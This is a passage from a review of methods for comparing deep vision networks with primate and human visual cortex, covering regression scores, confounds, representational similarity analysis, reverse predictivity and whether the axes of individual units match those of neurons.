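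*On the predictive and explanative roles of deep neural networks in neuroscience* (Farahat, 2025) cites Elmoznino and Bonner, Canatar and colleagues, and Schaeffer and colleagues for the finding that the dimensionality of the predictors and other technical properties can influence regression scores. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) draws a related lesson from Canatar and colleagues, that two layers can reach similar accuracy for different reasons. One layer may have a few strong directions that match the neurons closely, while the other has many directions that each match them loosely.

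High dimensionality might still be a real resemblance to the brain if IT's own activity also varies in many directions. But even then the resemblance would be very general, because two systems can both vary in a thousand directions without sharing a single feature. Researchers also disagree about how much of the difference between networks dimensionality explains, and Avitan and Golan list Conwell and colleagues among those with a contrasting view.

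### What an untrained network can predict

If generic properties raise the score, an untrained network should also predict neural responses to some extent, and the untrained convolutional networks of Gokce and Schrimpf did. A weighted sum of enough random filters can approximate the response of a neuron tuned to edges.

Untrained networks predict some visual areas better than others. Farahat concludes that random convolutional networks, if complex enough, predict early visual cortex well but late visual cortex poorly. In human IT, Storrs and colleagues found that trained networks accounted for 57 per cent more of the explainable variance than untrained ones, so training does improve the match to IT. But a researcher who wants to credit a score to *learned* features, such as a face unit, should compare it with the score of an untrained copy of the same network rather than with zero.

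Even this comparison can mislead, because a trained and an untrained network may reach the same score by predicting different parts of the brain's response. Nakamura and colleagues tested this with fMRI responses to 515 photographs in eight people, covering the areas from V1 to V4. They identified patterns of activity across an area that recurred reliably by splitting the repeated scans in half and predicting each half from the other. The first three patterns accounted for 89 per cent of the total weight on average. They then measured how much of each pattern each network's predictions covered. As a human reference, they used predictions from another person's brain, which covered 96 per cent of the leading pattern and, on a weighted average, 87 per cent of the first ten.

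In the brain areas tested, trained and untrained networks with nearly equal prediction accuracy often differed in coverage more than human brains usually do. In 29 comparisons, a trained network and an untrained one of the same architecture had accuracies within 0.01 of each other. In 23 of these, the gap in coverage was larger than in 90 per cent of the pairs of human brains with similarly close accuracies. The trained network covered more in 21 of those 23. The experiment did not include IT, where training has a larger effect on prediction accuracy.

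### Tests in which the right answer is known

Experimenters can use a model-recovery test to check directly whether a high score identifies the right model. They replace the brain with a network they already know, run the usual comparison, and see whether the best-scoring candidate is the correct one.

Han and colleagues ran such a test under conditions that no laboratory could match. Their recordings contained no noise, covered 3,000 units in each layer and came from a network whose architecture was always among the six candidates. The candidates were three convolutional networks, a transformer, a network that mixes information between image patches more simply than a transformer does, and CORnet-S, whose recurrent connections feed activity back into earlier steps. In nearly every case, the candidate with the right architecture had started training from different random weights than the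 recorded network, so its units were not simply copies. The images were 3,200 of the Majaj renderings.

Ridge regression gave the right architecture the highest median score for most layers, but not for several layers in three of the six networks. For some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, the best match was CORnet-S, which is recurrent. A neuroscientist with those scores would have concluded that the unknown system was recurrent. Researchers have drawn this kind of conclusion from scores. Han and colleagues cite one paper that argued for recurrence in the ventral stream partly because recurrent networks predicted it better, and another that stressed feedforward connections because purely feedforward networks matched the brain better.

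They also compared layers with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely the similarities among images in one layer match those in another, without fitting any weights. CKA ranked the right architecture first every time, although some wrong ones came close. The margin grew when the comparison included every unit in the target layer. This advantage over regression does not extend to individual units, because CKA does not change when a layer is rotated or rescaled. It would therefore score models A and B as a perfect match.

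Even in early layers, natural photographs and the Majaj renderings separated the architectures better than 135 images of textures and noise, the kind that Brain-Score uses for V1 and V2. Han and colleagues also ran a test closer to the situation with a real brain, whose exact architecture is never among the candidates. They left the target's exact architecture out of the candidates and asked only whether the target was convolutional or a transformer. The two families' scores often overlapped. With regression, the scores of 12 convolutional candidates and 14 transformers did not differ significantly at ten layers across three target networks.

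In the same paper, AlexNet predicted recordings across the macaque ventral stream about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet. A score that seems to leave plenty of room for improvement may therefore be the highest that even the right architecture could get with this method.

Avitan and Golan built the noise of real data into their test. They used human judgments instead of neural recordings because judgments are easier to simulate realistically. In the original experiment, people saw three photographs and picked the odd one out. Avitan and Golan took 20 networks and fitted a linear transformation to the last representational layer of each, so that similarities between the transformed image representations predicted 4.5 million of these choices. They then used each fitted network to generate artificial choices as inconsistent as those of real people, and compared how well all 20 networks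 predicted them after a new fit.

The test was meant to identify which network had generated the data, and guessing would have been right 5 per cent of the time. With a few thousand artificial choices for fitting, the test succeeded in fewer than 20 per cent of simulations, and with 100,000 in fewer than half. Even with 4.2 million, its success rate stayed below 80 per cent. The errors were systematic, as a network that OpenAI had trained to match images with captions repeatedly scored highest on data that other networks had generated. Using the same number of features for every network did not help. Adding ten more candidates lowered the success rate to about 70 per cent.

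Avitan and Golan traced many of the errors to the fitted transformation. It moved the representational geometry of every network closer to that of people, and the networks it changed most were the hardest to recover from their own data. Less flexible mappings made the networks easier to tell apart but worse at predicting human choices. The mapping that predicts best can therefore be poor at identifying the model. Avitan and Golan acknowledge that it is still unknown how severe this trade-off is for neural recordings, because recordings give many continuous values per image, whereas a person gives one choice.

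### Backgrounds and textures

A model can also score well without containing what the neuron responds to. Suppose model D has a unit for x₃, the amount of skin-like texture in a picture, but nothing for x₁, the shape of a face. If x₁ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.9 across a set of photographs, model D predicts the face neuron with a score of 0.9. On images where shape and texture vary independently, its score would be zero.

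Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, tested whether something similar affects the Majaj recordings. Brain-Score uses these recordings to measure how well networks model object recognition, so the unrelated backgrounds should not help prediction. They fitted the mapping with Brain-Score's own code and kept 168 pairs of images for the test, each pair showing the same object in the same pose on different backgrounds. The network received the same image as the monkey in the control condition, and the same object on the other background in the swap condition.

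Swapping the background more than halved the share of neural variance explained by each of the four networks tested. A large part of the score therefore came from features outside the object. Malhotra and Bowers add that the rest of the score may not reflect object recognition either, since the object has the same texture in both pictures.

The drop in the score after the backgrounds were swapped also shows that IT neurons respond to backgrounds and that the networks capture some of this response. If the neurons ignored backgrounds, replacing one random background with another would not change the average score. Even a perfect copy of IT would do worse after the swap. The experiment therefore rules out reading the score as a measure of object recognition, but it does not show that the networks predict IT by means that IT does not use. In the case of the supposed face feature, a layer could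 still predict a face region well partly because both respond to what surrounds the face.

Texture raises the same problem. People recognise objects mainly by shape, while many networks rely heavily on texture, and in ordinary photographs the two go together. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024) recorded EEG from 57 people who viewed 200 photographs, along with texture-only and object-only versions of them. They compared the similarities between images in the EEG with those in five networks. When people viewed the original photographs, network features computed from the originals predicted the EEG only marginally better than features computed from the texture versions, in which the objects were no longer recognisable. All five networks predicted the EEG best when people viewed textures.

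EEG cannot isolate IT, and Loke and colleagues generated their textures with a vision network, which might favour the kinds of features such networks compute. Unlike Malhotra and Bowers, they attribute the good predictions to a sensitivity to texture that brains and networks share. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* tests this more directly, with recordings from macaque IT and new objects whose shape, texture and pose varied independently. It reports a texture bias in the ventral stream itself. If that is right, a network that predicts IT through texture may resemble IT more than it resembles human behaviour.

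Such a resemblance would still be too coarse to confirm the details. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) summarised each network's response to a texture by the correlations between its features and compared the results with how people perceive textures. Networks with higher Brain-Scores did not have more human-like texture representations.

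### Pictures unlike those used for the fit

The mapping can use any correlation in the images used to fit it, including a confound, and its predictions may fail on images where that correlation breaks down. Benchmarks usually don't detect this because they draw the training and test images from the same set. In the Majaj recordings, for example, the test images show the same 64 objects as the training images, in new poses and on new backgrounds.

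Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, argue that networks predict brains and behaviour well only under these easy conditions. They cite Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, who found that representational geometries in networks and the human brain agreed much less for unfamiliar objects than for familiar ones. An overall score can also hide failures on image types that *were* part of the experiment. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* separates the scores by stimulus type. The V4 experiment used images distorted over windows of different widths, and predictivity fell sharply for windows wider than 1.6 degrees.

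When a mapping fails on new kinds of image, the layer may lack the feature that the neuron responds to, or it may contain that feature while the regression put much of the weight on a correlated one. The second can happen when both features predict the neuron's responses about equally well in the training images. For example, if a model has units for both face shape and skin texture, and the two are almost perfectly correlated in the training images, ridge regression would divide the weight between them and then predict poorly for a face carved in stone. Refitting the mapping on a few images of the new kind would help to distinguish these cases. If the score recovers on other images of that kind, the layer already had the information.

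This matters more for interpretability than a few lost points on a benchmark. Researchers want to know how a feature behaves in situations nobody thought to test, such as on images designed to cause errors, and a high score on ordinary photographs is weak evidence of that.

### The dispute over benchmarks

Bowers and colleagues (2022) began a long dispute about how to evaluate vision networks with an article objecting to studies that only measure how well a network predicts data, without varying anything to find out why. They argued that such studies tend to emphasise similarities between networks and people, whereas controlled experiments tend to reveal differences. *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* is their reply to the article's critics, who included the developers of Brain-Score.

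In their published comment, DiCarlo and six co-authors defended benchmarks as a way for a whole field to compare models openly, on common terms, and build on the best one. They regard vision networks as the leading models of the ventral stream and asked what better model their opponents could offer. A benchmark used this way can show which available model is best without showing that the model is right.

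Bowers and colleagues think the purpose of a test is to explain how vision works. They want severe tests, which are experiments that would very probably expose a false claim. They argue that even a score of 100 per cent would not reveal how a network makes its predictions. They also argue that a model need not work on photographs to be taken seriously. Some older models of human vision can process only line drawings or simple patterns, so they would score poorly on Brain-Score or could not be tested on it at all, yet they account for findings about human perception that current networks do not explain. Bowers and colleagues still recommend continued work on networks, among other approaches, although several commentators thought they wanted to abandon them. They also acknowledge a few controlled experiments in which networks behaved much like people.

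Other commentators doubted that controlled experiments would add up to a theory. Love and Mok cited the psychologist Allen Newell's 1973 warning that researchers cannot understand nature by testing one small hypothesis after another, as if playing twenty questions. Golan and 14 co-authors proposed a range of tests between two extremes. They argued that experiments with many natural images allow broad comparisons but may be inconclusive, while controlled experiments are more specific but depend on the theory that guided their design. Bowers and colleagues replied that no experiments fall between the two, because an experiment either manipulates a variable or does not.

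That reply is hard to reconcile with the work of Malhotra and Bowers. They found the background effect in the same recordings that Brain-Score uses, which was possible because the original experimenters had systematically varied objects, poses and backgrounds across thousands of images. A large benchmark can therefore contain controlled comparisons, but the existing score did not use them.

Better benchmarks could answer many of the objections. The confounds could be removed by using images that vary shape, texture and background separately, or by requiring test images to differ in kind from the training images. Adding more ordinary photographs would not remove them, because these properties would remain correlated. Baker and Elder ran an experiment on how people use the arrangement of an object's parts, and found that the networks they tested did not use it as people do. DiCarlo and co-authors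 later announced that Brain-Score would include the experiment, and said that some networks came within the noise ceiling of the human data.

Bowers and colleagues welcomed the addition but asked for a different way of scoring, one that measures the effect of the manipulation itself. If a manipulation accounts for 5 per cent of the variance in the responses, a network unaffected by it could still explain the other 95 per cent and rank near the top.

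When networks score equally well, Avitan and Golan recommend comparing them on images for which they predict different responses. Han and colleagues suggest, for example, testing whether distant parts of an image influence each other's effect on a response. This might separate architectures that process small windows of the image from those that connect every part of it to every other. But no images can separate models A and B, because their encoding models predict the same response to every image. To decide whether a network has a face unit or only a face direction spread over several units, researchers have to restrict the mapping or examine the units.

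## Comparing in both directions, and against a second brain

Besides giving models A and B the same score, regression from network to brain would give a perfect score even to a network full of features that the brain lacks. Predicting the network from the brain would expose those features. But in either direction, researchers need to know how strict a mapping can reasonably be and how high a score to expect. They can find out by comparing one animal with another, since a good model of a monkey's IT should match it about as well as a second monkey's IT does.

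### What the different measures ignore

Torres Diaz and Alvarez used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare AlexNet with newer networks. The RSA score is the correlation between two lists of dissimilarities between pairs of images, one list from the brain and one from the network. The dissimilarity of two images is often one minus the correlation between the patterns of activity they evoke. With 100 images, each list has 4,950 values, one for each pair.

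Like any measure based only on distances, RSA cannot show which neurons or units carry a feature. It also discards an area's average activity and which images activate it most, as Taylor and Kriegeskorte note in a talk abstract from the Vision Sciences Society's *Theory* (2025) session. Their variant, framed RSA, adds two artificial response patterns, one with zero activity everywhere and one with equal activity everywhere, and includes each image's distance from both. This made it easier to identify brain areas and network layers from their responses.

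One-to-one matching is much stricter. It pairs each unit with a single neuron and averages the correlations of the pairs, so no mixing of units can improve the score. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) uses a relative of this method, which takes each unit's highest correlation with any single unit of the other system, on networks and on the IT neurons of two macaques. Strict pairing fails when the two systems differ in size. Soft matching, a method by Khosla and Williams, lets each unit spread its match over several neurons. It chooses weights Tᵢⱼ, zero or positive, that maximise

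Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

where Cᵢⱼ is the correlation between unit i and neuron j. With *m* units and *n* neurons, each unit's weights must add up to 1/*m* and each neuron's to 1/*n*. If *m* and *n* are equal, the best solution is a one-to-one matching.

The invented models from before show how these measures differ. Suppose IT consisted of just two neurons, one responding to x₁ (how much a picture looks like a face) and one to x₂ (fur). Model E has units for both, plus units for x₃ and x₄, two properties to which IT does not respond, such as a watermark and the fine grain of the photograph. If all four properties vary independently and to the same extent, the scores are as follows, with RSA computed from squared distances:

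| Model and its units | Regression, model to brain | Regression, brain to model | Soft matching | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: x₁, x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| C: x₁, 10x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| E: x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

Of the mixing in model B and the exaggerated fur in model C, soft matching detects only the mixing and RSA only the fur. Regression from brain to model detects only the surplus in model E. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2024 studies in which the rankings of real networks also change with the measure.

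RSA is also biased because a feature affects the distances between images in proportion to how much activity it accounts for, which may not reflect its importance to the network. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to compute several properties of their input and found that simple properties accounted for more of the variance than complex ones, even when the networks computed both equally well. Two networks that shared only the simple properties could therefore look nearly identical under RSA. The penalty in ridge regression has a similar effect.

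### The NeuroAI Turing Test

In Alan Turing's test, a machine passes if people cannot tell its behaviour from a person's. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes also requiring that a model's internal activity differ from a brain's no more than one brain's activity differs from another's. Researchers choose a measure of this difference and apply it to every pair of animals, then to the model and each animal. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of scores and the model is not systematically further from the animals than they are from each other. A model of the whole organism must also pass a behavioural test, but researchers can test a model of a single area on that area alone.

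Current networks look much better by this standard than against the noise ceiling, because monkeys differ from one another. Feather and colleagues put the best networks at about 90 per cent of the monkey-to-monkey score on the Majaj recordings and conclude that the field has nearly exhausted that benchmark. Kar and DiCarlo (2025), in *Inter-individual Variability in Primate Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations*, compared IT responses to 640 images in eight macaques. Linear regression from one monkey to another explained only about 60 per cent of the variance, even after they extrapolated to correct for the limited number of recorded neurons. If the same held for other recordings, a network that explained half of the explainable variance in IT would fall 50 percentage points short of the noise ceiling but only ten short of a second monkey.

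Kar and DiCarlo also simulated the comparison under four assumptions about how one monkey's neurons relate to another's: identical copies, linear mixtures, non-linear transformations, or a blend of linear and non-linear transformations. They took the artificial neurons from ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Neither identical copies nor linear mixtures alone could explain the real data, although some neurons had nearly identical counterparts in other animals.

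Passing the NeuroAI Turing Test can be weak evidence, however. Two monkeys, as in the Majaj recordings, give only two scores (one for each direction), and a model gives two more. A rank test comparing two scores with two can never reach the usual significance threshold, however bad the model is, so the result depends entirely on comparing the averages. Equal averages can also hide different failures, since a second monkey and a network might each explain 60 per cent of the variance in a monkey's IT without explaining the same 60 per cent.

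Feather and colleagues add that the background-swapping experiment of Malhotra and Bowers needed a comparison between animals too, since IT itself responds to backgrounds.

### The strictest mapping that still links two animals

The NeuroAI Turing Test leaves the choice of measure open. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, propose also basing that choice on comparisons between animals. They define the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of functions that still maps responses between animals as accurately as possible. One set is stricter than another if it is a proper subset of it, as one-to-one matchings are of linear maps. They propose using this class to compare a model with an animal in both directions, because any animal in the population can serve as either predictor or target.

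Nobody can search all possible functions, so Thobani and colleagues compared a handful of familiar methods. A good candidate should predict an area's responses from the same area in another animal, but it should not make different areas look alike. They measured the combination with a silhouette score,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is an area's average dissimilarity from the same area in other animals and b is its average dissimilarity from other areas. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.6, the score is 0.5. A method that is too strict makes a large, while one that is too flexible makes b small.

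Thobani and colleagues began with artificial animals, which were copies of AlexNet trained from different random starting weights. Linear regression between copies did only moderately well in the middle layers because of the activation function, which turns a unit's weighted sum into its output. Before this step, the sums in any two copies were close to linear mixtures of each other. The activation function squashes negative sums towards zero, and since each copy mixed its features differently, each lost different details. They therefore undid the activation function in one copy, fitted a linear map, and applied the function again to predict the other copy. This predicted outputs almost as well as a seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns, and it distinguished layers better. Soft matching was worse than linear regression at both predicting outputs and distinguishing layers.

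The methods ranked in the same order on recordings from 31 mice, where soft matching did worst, linear regression did better, and an approximate version of the new method did best. In human fMRI data, correcting for the activation function did not noticeably improve on ridge regression, possibly because each measurement averages over so many neurons. Requiring most weights to be zero made the results worse. The mouse result fits Kar and DiCarlo's finding that linear maps do not fully account for the differences between monkeys, although Thobani and colleagues did not estimate the class for macaque IT.

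They conclude that predicting accurately does not conflict with identifying a mechanism. This is compatible with Avitan and Golan's finding that the most flexible mapping predicted best but often picked the wrong network, because the two groups tested different abilities. The silhouette score measures whether a method can tell V1 from V4, or one layer from another. A mapping can do that well and still fail Avitan and Golan's test, which was to find the right network among 20 candidates.

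Comparing in both directions helped separate models. Thobani and colleagues tested topographic networks, whose training rewards them for placing units with similar responses close together, as the cortex does. Regression from these networks to human brain activity barely distinguished them from ordinary networks, but regression in the other direction separated the two clearly and favoured topographic networks trained with a moderate reward.

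The best mappings found so far are still too loose for claims about single features. They all allow linear mixing, so models A and B would remain tied. Thobani and colleagues suspect that the true class of mappings is stricter, allowing mixing only within small groups of neurons.

### Predicting units from neurons

Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, developed the brain-to-network comparison for macaque IT. They fit a separate regression to predict each unit in a layer from the recorded neurons, then scored it on new images. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026.

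York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) says the main experiment used 1,320 natural or realistic synthetic images of ten kinds of object, including bears, faces, chairs and planes. Another 300 images showed the same objects as outlines, drawings, simplified shapes or artistic variations. An earlier conference abstract, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), describes recordings from 288 IT sites in two macaques as they distinguished between two of the objects at a time. It reports results for three convolutional networks and a transformer.

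Networks that explained about 50 per cent of the variance in IT often contained units that IT could not predict, whereas prediction between monkeys worked about equally well in both directions. The invented model E behaves like these networks. Its four units predict both IT neurons perfectly, but those neurons predict only the units for x₁ and x₂, so the average score in that direction is 0.5. A second monkey whose neurons carried x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ would score 1 in both directions.

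Muzellec and Kar call the units that IT predicts well "common" and those it predicts badly "unique". To test whether the difference matters for behaviour, they measured how well 80 people could tell the objects apart in each image. In the conference abstract, the 10% of units that IT predicted best were better at predicting both human and monkey performance than the 10% it predicted worst. Similarly, the IT neurons that another monkey's IT predicted well were better at predicting human behaviour.

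This supports the idea that common units carry information that primates use, but it is still a correlation, and the choice of task could also explain it. The behavioural task was to recognise objects, and IT responds strongly to objects, so units that respond to objects would be both easier to predict from IT and more useful for predicting object recognition. To show that the *network* relies more on its common units, researchers would have to disable them and measure the effect on its answers.

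Feature labels for the unique units are hard to check against recordings. If no weighted sum of the recorded IT neurons predicts a unit's responses, the recordings can neither confirm nor refute its label. These may also be the units people most want to check, because a network that relies on watermarks uses features that primates probably don't share.

Some ways of raising forward predictivity seem to create more of this surplus. In *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, Muzellec reports that larger capacity and training for a single task improved predictions of IT but lowered reverse predictivity, while networks trained on several behaviourally meaningful tasks improved in both directions. The animal's task can also affect forward scores. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* found that networks predicted IT less well when monkeys performed a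 task than when they only looked, but overall reverse predictivity did not differ significantly.

### Can a few hundred sites predict a whole layer?

The asymmetry might arise from recording only part of IT. Suppose a layer's activity varies equally in 1,000 independent directions and IT as a whole carries all of them. Recordings from 288 sites can capture at most 288 directions, so even without noise they could explain no more than 29 per cent of the layer's variance. The layer could still predict every site perfectly. The comparison would then show a strong asymmetry even though the layer contained nothing absent from IT. Real layers concentrate their variance in fewer directions, which makes the problem smaller, but noise in the recordings makes it larger. Thobani and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet worked out how recording only some of the neurons affects predictions from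 brain to network.

Muzellec and Kar answer that predictions between monkeys are equally accurate in both directions, and they take this as confirmation that the mismatch is real. The symmetry rules out a fitting procedure that always favours one direction. But it does not fully answer the objection, because both monkeys have few recorded sites, and a shortage that affects both equally would leave the comparison symmetric.

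The size of the scores between monkeys is more informative. In the figures from Feather and colleagues, one monkey's sites predicted the other's slightly better than an entire network layer did, even though the Majaj recordings contain only 168 IT sites in total. A sample that small could hardly predict another monkey's neurons if IT's activity were spread evenly over thousands of directions. So a modest sample seems to capture much of what two monkeys share in their responses to those images, though it could still miss a feature that only a few neurons encode.

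Muzellec and Kar released software, *Reverse Predictivity* on PyPI (a public repository of Python code), that can repeat the analysis with random subsets of the neurons, so researchers can plot the reverse score against the number of sites. If the curve were still climbing steeply at 288 sites, that would favour the sampling explanation. A more direct check would be to replace the brain with a second network, keep 288 of its units, add realistic noise, and try to predict the first network from them. If the scores were as low as those from IT, the small sample could account for the result.

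Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, changed the network and kept the sites fixed. They used the IT sites of the Majaj recordings and trained versions of ResNet-50 without labels. In a typical layer, the variance of the i-th principal component falls off roughly as

λᵢ ∝ i^−α

so a larger α packs the variance into fewer directions. An extra term in the training objective pushed α upwards. In the networks with the highest α, between 1.2 and 1.6, reverse predictivity reached 29 per cent, compared with 12 per cent in the original network.

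The same sites could therefore predict more than twice as much of a layer once its activity had become simpler, so the sites alone do not determine the score. This does not refute the sampling objection, which also implies that a layer with fewer strong directions is easier to predict from a small sample. The networks also did not simply become more like IT, because forward predictivity fell. Kostousov and colleagues call that loss modest, but their combined score, the harmonic mean of both directions, rose only from about 20 to 31 per cent, which implies that forward predictivity fell from roughly 60 per cent to the low 30s.

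The advantage of topographic networks may have a similar source. In another abstract from the Vision Sciences Society session, Deb and colleagues report that topographic training lowers the dimensionality of a network's activity. Researchers should compare a high reverse score with that of a network of similar dimensionality that lacks the supposed brain-like ingredient before interpreting it as a sign of shared features.

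### Patterns across areas

A network may match one area well without reproducing how that area relates to the rest of the visual system. Höfling and colleagues tested this by comparing 47 networks with areas throughout the visual cortex, using fMRI scans of ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. Under linear regression, the best networks matched or beat the person-to-person score in almost every area, so they would pass a plain comparison of averages.

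Part of that success comes from a weak standard. One person's scans contain measurement noise, which makes them worse at predicting another's, while a network's activity contains none. When Höfling and colleagues averaged the scans of nine people and used the average to predict a tenth person's, the standard rose substantially.

Their main proposal is alignment pattern analysis. They compare one person's V1 with every visual area of another person, which gives a list of scores. V1 should match V1 best, neighbouring areas less well, and distant areas worst. They then replace the first person's V1 with a network layer, compute the same list, and correlate the two lists. They repeat this for every area. The lists were very consistent between people and differed from area to area. For several areas, they also resembled the pattern of physical connections between areas, which other researchers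 had estimated from the brains of 1,065 people.

No network reproduced these lists as well as another person's brain did. V-JEPA 2, a family of networks that learn from video, had the highest ordinary scores overall but did badly on this comparison for most areas. Under regression, its layers predicted V1 and higher areas about equally well, although features in the real visual system grow more complex from one stage to the next. Networks that tied on ordinary scores often had quite different lists, so the analysis left far fewer leading candidates for most areas.

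The main results use RSA on fMRI data, so they have the limits of both. They don't concern individual neurons, and a network that matches the pattern across brain areas could still have arrived at its features differently from the brain.

### Agreement on particular decisions

Much of what a layer encodes may be irrelevant to a given task, and agreement on irrelevant features can raise a similarity score. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei compare only the directions that separate two categories. For faces and cars, for example, they find the direction in IT and V4 activity that best separates the two, and do the same in the network's second-to-last layer. This gives each image one number per system for how face-like or car-like it is. They correlate these numbers separately within faces and within cars, because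 otherwise any two systems that could tell faces from cars would appear to agree.

On the Majaj recordings, this method gave a correlation of 0.57 between the two monkeys. The average correlation between 43 networks and the monkeys was only 0.29, even though the networks agreed with each other about as well as the monkeys did. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet agreed less with the monkeys (correlation −0.70). Neither larger training sets nor adversarial training improved the agreement.

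Feather and colleagues found networks that reached 90 per cent of the monkey-to-monkey score on these same recordings. The two results are compatible because the methods allow different amounts of adjustment. Regression uses the neural data to find the mixture of units that best fits each site. Qian and colleagues choose the direction within each system separately, using only the category labels, so the neural data do not affect the direction chosen in the network. A layer could contain nearly everything needed to predict IT and still separate faces from cars using other features.

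Qian and colleagues first reduce each system to its leading principal components, which may work against the networks because it could remove features that matter for the task but account for little variance. They report that their results hold up when they vary the procedure. Linsley and colleagues also found a negative trend for IT predictivity, using a different method. Still, all the neural evidence here comes from two monkeys, and the best direction for an outside observer to read out may not be the one the animal uses.

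### A shared core and the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola, 2024) is that networks trained on large and varied data tend to converge on the same representation, because enough data about the world is compatible with only one geometry. Huh and colleagues speculated that the brain's visual representations are another instance of that geometry. If this held exactly, the representations of larger networks should keep getting closer to the brain's.

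The dimensions that recur across very different networks are some of the best evidence for convergence. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner found that the brain shares a small number of these dimensions, and Hebart linked them to better predictions of macaque IT. Units unique to one network seem to be linked to worse predictions.

Mineault suggests that both can be true, because Chen and Bonner's method is mainly sensitive to the directions in which activity varies most, while networks also have a long tail of weak ones. Suppose a layer shares 10 strong directions with the brain, each with a variance of 10, and also has 1,000 weak directions of its own, each with a variance of 0.05. The weak directions make up 99 per cent of the layer's directions and a third of its total variance. If the brain had only the 10 shared directions, the layer would still score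 0.999 on RSA based on squared distances.

Reverse predictivity in this layer depends on how the units line up with the directions. If every unit carried a single direction, the brain could predict only 10 of the 1,010 units, for an average of 1 per cent. If every unit were a random mixture of all the directions, the brain could predict roughly two thirds of the variance in a typical unit. An average reverse score therefore does not measure how many dimensions are unique to the network, and mixing can make those dimensions hard to spot from the units alone.

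Mineault concludes that networks and brains are not converging fully, because IT scores have stopped rising and many networks seem to have features the brain lacks. He suggests that some of these extra features may be brittle and not support generalisation, and notes that adversarially trained networks have higher reverse predictivity. This result and that of Qian and colleagues can both hold, despite seeming at odds, because a network can lose features that IT lacks without beginning to separate faces from cars as monkeys do.

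Höfling and colleagues suggest why convergence might stop at a shared core. Natural images have strong regularities, and any system that adapts to them may develop a similar set of general-purpose features. Systems can then use those features to solve a task in many ways. Conwell and Bonner reached a compatible view in the Vision Sciences Society session after comparing more than 1,200 networks with human fMRI data. They suggest that the ventral stream may work more as a vocabulary of features for recognition than as the place where recognition happens.

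A weaker form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis therefore remains plausible, in which capable visual systems share their strongest and most general features but differ in many others. It supports the first premise of the argument from brain alignment only for the shared features, not for everything in a layer. A face direction may well be one of the shared features, since faces are common in photographs and important to primates. Researchers who want to check its label against recordings should first test whether IT can predict that direction.

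## Whether individual features and axes match

The second, more specific premise of the argument from brain alignment is that particular units or directions in the network correspond to particular neurons or directions in the brain. Predicting a face direction from IT is not enough to confirm its label. If IT can predict two directions in a layer, say one for faces and one for fur, it can also predict any mixture of the two, so good prediction does not single out the face direction.

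The usual scores cannot test that premise because they stay the same when the axes rotate, which is why linear regression and RSA gave models A and B the same scores. Only a comparison whose result can change under rotation counts as evidence for the label.

### Comparisons that depend on the axes

One-to-one matching depends on the axes because it never mixes units. Sparse regression relaxes this by predicting each neuron from a few units. In *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026) varied the limit from 5 to 1,000 units per neuron when predicting recordings from V1, V2 and V4. Trained networks were generally easiest to distinguish from untrained ones when the limit was low. In V1, the untrained network needed hundreds of units per neuron to come close to a network trained on object labels. But even five units can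 mix features, so a good sparse fit narrows down the possible matches without establishing one.

Another option is to forbid negative weights. Model B can still predict the face neuron perfectly, because both of its weights are ½. But predicting a neuron that responds to fur takes weights of ½ and −½. Without the negative weight, the best prediction uses only the unit x₁ + x₂ and scores 0.71. The restriction is stronger when it applies in both directions. If two systems of the same size, neither with redundant units, predict each other perfectly without negative weights, their units must match one to one, apart from differences in scale. This is because a matrix and its inverse can both lack negative entries only if each row and column has exactly one nonzero entry.

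Such tests can also be too strict. Only some IT neurons in one monkey have near-identical counterparts in another, so a model unit that matches no single neuron may do no worse than a neuron from a second monkey.

Researchers can therefore compare a strict one-to-one matching score before and after rotating either system's axes. If rotation lowers the score, the two systems' axes have something in common beyond their representational geometry, and the axes are called privileged. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, argue that both brains and networks have privileged axes, so the tuning of individual neurons is not arbitrary.

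The brain has neurons selective for faces, places and food, perhaps because these categories matter to people. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* notes that networks also develop units selective for particular classes, even though these categories have no special importance for them. It considers whether the two systems might instead settle on the same axes because the activation function makes some axes better suited to the task than others.

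*Complete or Sparse* proves that, under certain conditions, each unit in the best possible network represents exactly one underlying property of the images. The network must have as many units as there are properties, and its activity must be low and never negative. The proof also assumes that the properties are never negative, and in simulations the match between units and properties deteriorated substantially without this assumption. Real neurons have non-negative firing rates and use energy for each spike, but it is much less clear whether the visual world consists of a fixed list of suitable properties.

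### Single units and single neurons in a face region

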